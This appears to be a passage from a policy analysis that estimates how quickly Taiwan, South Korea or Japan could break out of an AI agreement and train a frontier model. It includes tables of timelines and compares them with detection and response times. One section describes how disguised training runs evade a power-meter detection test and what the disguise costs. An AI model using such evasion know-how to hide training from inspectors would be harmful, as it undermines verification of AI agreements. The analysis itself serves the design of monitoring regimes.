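Taiwan could add as many chips from its production lines as it could power. The calculation assumes a cluster of 160,000 H100-equivalents, and export figures show that supply would not be an obstacle. Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*, reports that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports from January to August 2026, or about $5.5 billion a week. This category includes ordinary computers and excludes accelerators exported as parts. Even so, one week of these exports is worth about three times as much as the cluster's accelerators.

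South Korea and Japan could take only imported accelerators that their owners had not yet installed. If about three months pass between a chip's sale and its first use, and the two countries' computing power is growing as fast as the world's, these chips equal about 35% of the installed stock. That brings South Korea's total to about 80,000 H100-equivalents and Japan's to 100,000.

The Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee provides a guide to installation times. By Epoch AI's count, it grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, about 18,000 a month. At that pace, Taiwan would need about nine months to install its 160,000. Colossus 1 had Nvidia's full support, which Taiwan would lack in a breakout, but Taiwan's server makers are unusually experienced.

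An independent supply means a chip designed and made in the state, with foreign companies still servicing the factories. The calculation uses 30 months to volume production for Taiwan, 10 for South Korea's existing Rebel-Quad chip and 48 for Japan. Each state then installs 160,000 H100-equivalents, which run at only 15% utilisation because their software is new.

### The results

All times are in months. Preparation overlaps with obtaining and installing the chips, so the stages don't add up to the total. Where three figures appear, they are for 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The range applies to the middle figure. At the low end, training takes half as long and everything before it takes a third less time; at the high end, training takes twice as long and everything before it a third more.

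| State and source of chips | Obtain | Install and power | Prepare | Train | Total | Range | Longest stage, middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, installed | 2 | 3 | 24 | 5 / 27 / 109 | 29 / 51 / 133 | 30–86 | Training |
| South Korea, installed | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 / 21 / 85 | 13 / 30 / 94 | 17–54 | Training |
| Japan, installed | 2 | 3 | 18 | 3 / 16 / 63 | 21 / 34 / 81 | 20–56 | Preparation |
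| Taiwan, with redirected chips | Under 1 | 9 | 24 | 1 / 6 / 24 | 25 / 30 / 48 | 19–44 | Preparation |
| South Korea, with redirected chips | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 / 12 / 48 | 11 / 21 / 57 | 12–36 | Training |
| Japan, with redirected chips | 1 | 6 | 18 | 2 / 10 / 38 | 20 / 28 / 56 | 17–43 | Preparation |
| Taiwan, independent supply | 30 | 3 | 24 | 2 / 12 / 48 | 35 / 45 / 81 | 28–68 | Obtaining chips |
| South Korea, independent supply | 10 | 3 | 9 | 2 / 12 / 48 | 15 / 25 / 61 | 15–41 | Training |
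| Japan, independent supply | 48 | 3 | 18 | 2 / 12 / 48 | 53 / 63 / 99 | 40–92 | Obtaining chips |
| All three together, with redirected chips | Under 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 / 3 / 13 | 10 / 12 / 22 | 8–18 | Preparation |

Redirecting chips shortens Taiwan's breakout time by 21 months, far more than South Korea's or Japan's. But Taiwan still finishes last, because its cluster is ready after about nine months but its researchers aren't ready until month 24. If Taiwan doubled the cluster without delaying it, its total breakout time would fall by only three months.

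At the high value, any single state would need at least four years, and few governments would complete a run that long. At the low value, South Korea could match the frontier in about a year with chips it already has. The difference depends on how efficient a newcomer's methods are.

The totals for installed chips are probably too low because they leave too little time for experiments. South Korea would have only four months for these between collecting its 45,000 H100-equivalents and starting the final run, or about 28% of the computing time in one middle-sized run without repeats. Even the relatively economical MiniMax used more than three times as much computing power on other research and development as on its final run.

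### What changes the answer

The next table starts from the case with redirected chips and the middle value, then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 21 | 28 |
| The state starts from an open-weight model | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Foreign suppliers cut support on the first day | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| The clusters planned for 2027 and 2028 already exist | 30 | 14 | 7 |
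| The target is to pass the frontier | 49 | 84 | 70 |

An open-weight model would almost eliminate the differences between the three states' breakout times. It would cut preparation to about 9 months in Taiwan, 5 in South Korea and 6 in Japan. Taiwan gains most because it has the most to learn, and its larger cluster then gives it a slight lead. Finishing preparation before the decision to break out would save no more time, since the state would still have to wait for its cluster.

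The downloaded model would still need a lot of improvement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, about the same as the average gap across all capabilities. If an agreement also stopped developers from releasing new open-weight models, this gap would stop shrinking and the state would have to close it alone.

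A cutoff on the first day would slow each state but not stop it. The estimate assumes that losing American AI systems makes preparation 25% longer and that losing Nvidia's help reduces utilisation to 20%. Japan's figure could be worse if American cloud companies locked users out. A cutoff would do much more harm to an independent chip programme.

The planned clusters would change the ranking completely. South Korea's frontier project would have about 88,000 H100-equivalents, and Japan's Noetra about 240,000 from June 2028. If both teams had already trained lawful models on these clusters, three more months of preparation might be enough. Japan would then need 7 months and South Korea 14. At the low reference value, Japan would need about 4 months and South Korea about 5. Taiwan has no comparable project, so its breakout time would not change.

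Passing the frontier is much harder. The table's totals include a final run at the high value and an equal amount of computing power for experiments, some of which can run during preparation. These totals are minimums because the preparation times are for copying known results, and the time needed for new discoveries can't be planned. A state might also need a much larger laboratory. Google DeepMind used roughly 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Taiwan's plants package that many in two to four weeks, but running them would take 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, and the island is struggling to supply one site with 160 megawatts.

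### What the three would have together

A joint breakout could combine Taiwanese accelerators, Korean memory and the larger power grids of South Korea and Japan. The estimate assumes one site of 150,000 H100-equivalents in each of those two countries, with Korean teams leading the training. The sites would be ready after about eight months, and preparation would take nine. The middle run would finish in month 12. Starting from an open-weight model would save less than a month, because training would still have to wait for the clusters. Passing the frontier would take at least 29 months.

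The three could train several models this way without making a chip of their own design. They would have much more trouble keeping their factories running afterwards. They would still lack:

- EUV scanners, and most of the parts and specialists needed to repair them.
- Chip design software and many of the ready-made circuit designs used with it.
- Several American machines for etching, coating and measuring wafers, although Japanese companies make substitutes for many of them.
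- Most of the optical transceivers that connect large clusters.
- Fuel, helium, gallium and germanium.

*Clash or Consensus*, an American study of the chip industry's politics, estimated that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands control about 90% of production capacity for advanced chipmaking equipment. A joint breakout would have only Japan's share of that capacity. In the four periods covered by the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, 17% to 20% of Taiwan's chipmaking equipment imports came directly from the United States. Taiwan's dependence on American toolmakers is greater than these figures indicate, because those companies also ship machines from factories in Asia.

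The three states share a weakness in raw materials, so pooling their supplies wouldn't help much. During the Gulf crisis in April 2026, SemiAnalysis recorded a meaningful fall in the Middle East's exports of helium and naphtha, an oil product that chemical companies use to make many industrial materials.

Without foreign service, the EUV lines might keep working at a useful rate for 6 to 12 months. Older equipment might last one to two years, because Japanese engineers could maintain much of it and factories could strip some machines to repair others. These are guesses. ASML could end EUV production on the first day if its reported remote shutdown works.

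If output halves at regular intervals, the total that the factories still produce is:

remaining output = normal monthly output × half-life in months ÷ 0.69

Even if the half-life were only one month, Taiwan would produce about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, 12 times the number assumed for the joint clusters. The condition of the machines would therefore hardly affect the three states' first model, but it would decide whether they could remain AI powers for several years. However, processing a wafer requires every type of machine, so losing one irreplaceable type could stop production far sooner than this formula implies.

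### Whether they could act together

The record of the Chip 4 group suggests that the three states would find it very hard to agree. The United States proposed this semiconductor alliance with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in March 2022. South Korea was reluctant from the start because China was its largest market (ThePrint's *US plans semiconductor alliance with Taiwan, South Korea, and Japan*). Korean companies such as Samsung also feared having to share trade secrets (Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners*). Japan wanted a narrower scope if South Korea joined, because of their dispute over the 2019 export restrictions (The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over China's Retaliation and International Conflicts Hinder US-Led CHIPS Act*).

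The Diplomat (2023) dates the Chip 4 group's formation to September 2022. Global Taiwan Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities for the Chip 4 Group* (2022) reports that the first meeting produced few public details and no concrete plan for another. The full group met online on 16 February 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest* reports that the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial mission there, hosted the meeting and that Seoul sent an official from its mission in Taipei. More than a year later, *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply* (Lee, 2024) still called the alliance "proposed".

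An August 2026 article in Taiwan News concludes that Chip 4 has led to little policy coordination because of tensions among its members and pressure from China. Neither Japan nor South Korea has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and the article warns that a formal body of the three governments would invite coercion from Beijing. It describes smaller projects through semi-official channels as more promising, since Japan and Taiwan have deepened their cooperation on chips. But a breakout would require the three to place their chips, electricity and researchers under one command.

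Each government also wants its own country to become the third major AI power. The finished model would be easy to copy for all three, but the country hosting a cluster could refuse to share the model or keep the cluster for itself. South Korea and Japan would have to help seize American companies' chips while depending on American troops for defense.

Chip 4 took about 11 months to go from the American proposal to the February 2023 meeting, with Washington pushing for it. If the three needed as long to agree on a breakout, the joint total would rise from 12 months to 23, slightly longer than South Korea would need alone. A sudden loss of American protection might persuade them to move faster. Otherwise, a joint breakout is unlikely, and other countries would probably hear of the talks before any chips moved.

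### Comparison with detection and response

Other governments have time to stop a breakout if this is positive:

time left = breakout time − detection time − response time

American officials needed about 15 months after discovering South Korea's nuclear programme to get the French reprocessing plant cancelled, which gives a rough estimate of response time. Taiwan closed its reactor faster in 1988, so 15 months is a cautious figure.

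If Taiwan seized accelerators, others would know within a week and could complete a 15-month response with about 15 months to spare. If South Korea or Japan redirected chips and others noticed after about a month, the margin would be 5 months for South Korea and 12 for Japan. If a state trained secretly on installed chips and others took six months to notice, the margin would be 30 months for Taiwan, 9 for South Korea and 13 for Japan. An independent chip programme would leave even more time in Taiwan and Japan, because suppliers would notice it years before the model was ready. In South Korea, such a programme would leave about nine months if others noticed it within a month. If the three states worked together, they would finish about three months before the response was complete.

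The planned clusters would leave much less time. Japan would need 7 months in mid-2028 and might escape notice for six of them. South Korea would need 14 months, less than the response alone would take. In Gan's illustrative model, two rival governments are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring once a follower can catch up in less than about 6.9 months plus any time needed to restart. Japan would be almost at that limit, but the model covers two leading AI powers, so it is only a loose guide to Japan.

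Power meters could shorten the detection time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's electricity use. It catches most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise the researchers found, about one run in seven is still undetected after a day, but the run needs 93% more computing power for the same result. For South Korea's installed chips, that would lengthen training from 21 months to about 41. Inspectors need meters at the site, so the method would work at Noetra's declared cluster but not at one they didn't know about.

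Other states could also respond by resuming their own AI programmes. American and Chinese developers would still have their teams and far more chips, so they could probably stay ahead of a state trying to match the old frontier. In that case, the breakout would end the agreement and leave the state with only a model somewhat behind the leaders'. This should discourage a state that wants a lasting advantage, but not one that mainly fears losing access to foreign AI.

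### How much faster a determined state could move

A government fighting for survival might accept costs that these estimates treat as obstacles, and so could move faster. Taiwan could fill four sites at once with a total of 640,000 H100-equivalents, which would use about a fifth as much electricity as TSMC. The middle run would then take about six weeks. If Taiwan started from an open-weight model, it could finish in about 11 months, compared with 30 months in the central estimate.

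Money alone would not remove most of the remaining delay. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, so it would be worth paying at least double the normal price of electricity to open a year sooner. Despite this incentive, many companies still wait years for grid connections, though a government could move its own project to the front of the queue.

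Experienced researchers would be harder to obtain than electricity. At an assumed $5 million each per year, 200 of them would cost $1 billion, less than the accelerators for one cluster. But many would still refuse, and employees the government forced to help could work slowly or inform foreign officials. Of the three states, South Korea would have the least trouble obtaining researchers.

A government willing to accept heavy losses would also care less about tariffs and blacklists, so threats of punishment would be a weak deterrent. An agreement therefore needs to limit what a state can do quickly, for instance by having inspectors count accelerators in Taiwanese warehouses before large stocks build up.

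### Whether such uncertain estimates are useful

The ranges are wide, and a critic could reasonably say that an estimate of 12 to 36 months for South Korea is too imprecise to base a treaty on. Some uncertainties matter less than others, however. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies that designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with the 5.4 million calculated earlier from spending. With the lower figure, Taiwan would need 2.3 days instead of 1.9 to produce the chips for its cluster, which makes no difference to a breakout lasting many months.

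By contrast, an error of a third in Taiwan's preparation time changes the result by eight months. A government that wanted better estimates should therefore study how quickly inexperienced teams learn to train large models. It would also help to know the number of experienced researchers in each state and the true size of Japan's installed stock, which inspectors could establish fairly easily.

Even Taiwan's shortest time with redirected chips, 19 months, is longer than the detection and response times combined. South Korea's range of 12 to 36 months includes times both shorter and longer than that total, so an agreement should use the low end when setting how often to inspect Korean clusters. The agreement would also need new estimates whenever a state installed a large cluster or a developer released a much better open-weight model. If Taiwan started from an open-weight model, its breakout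 time of 15 months would already leave no time to spare.
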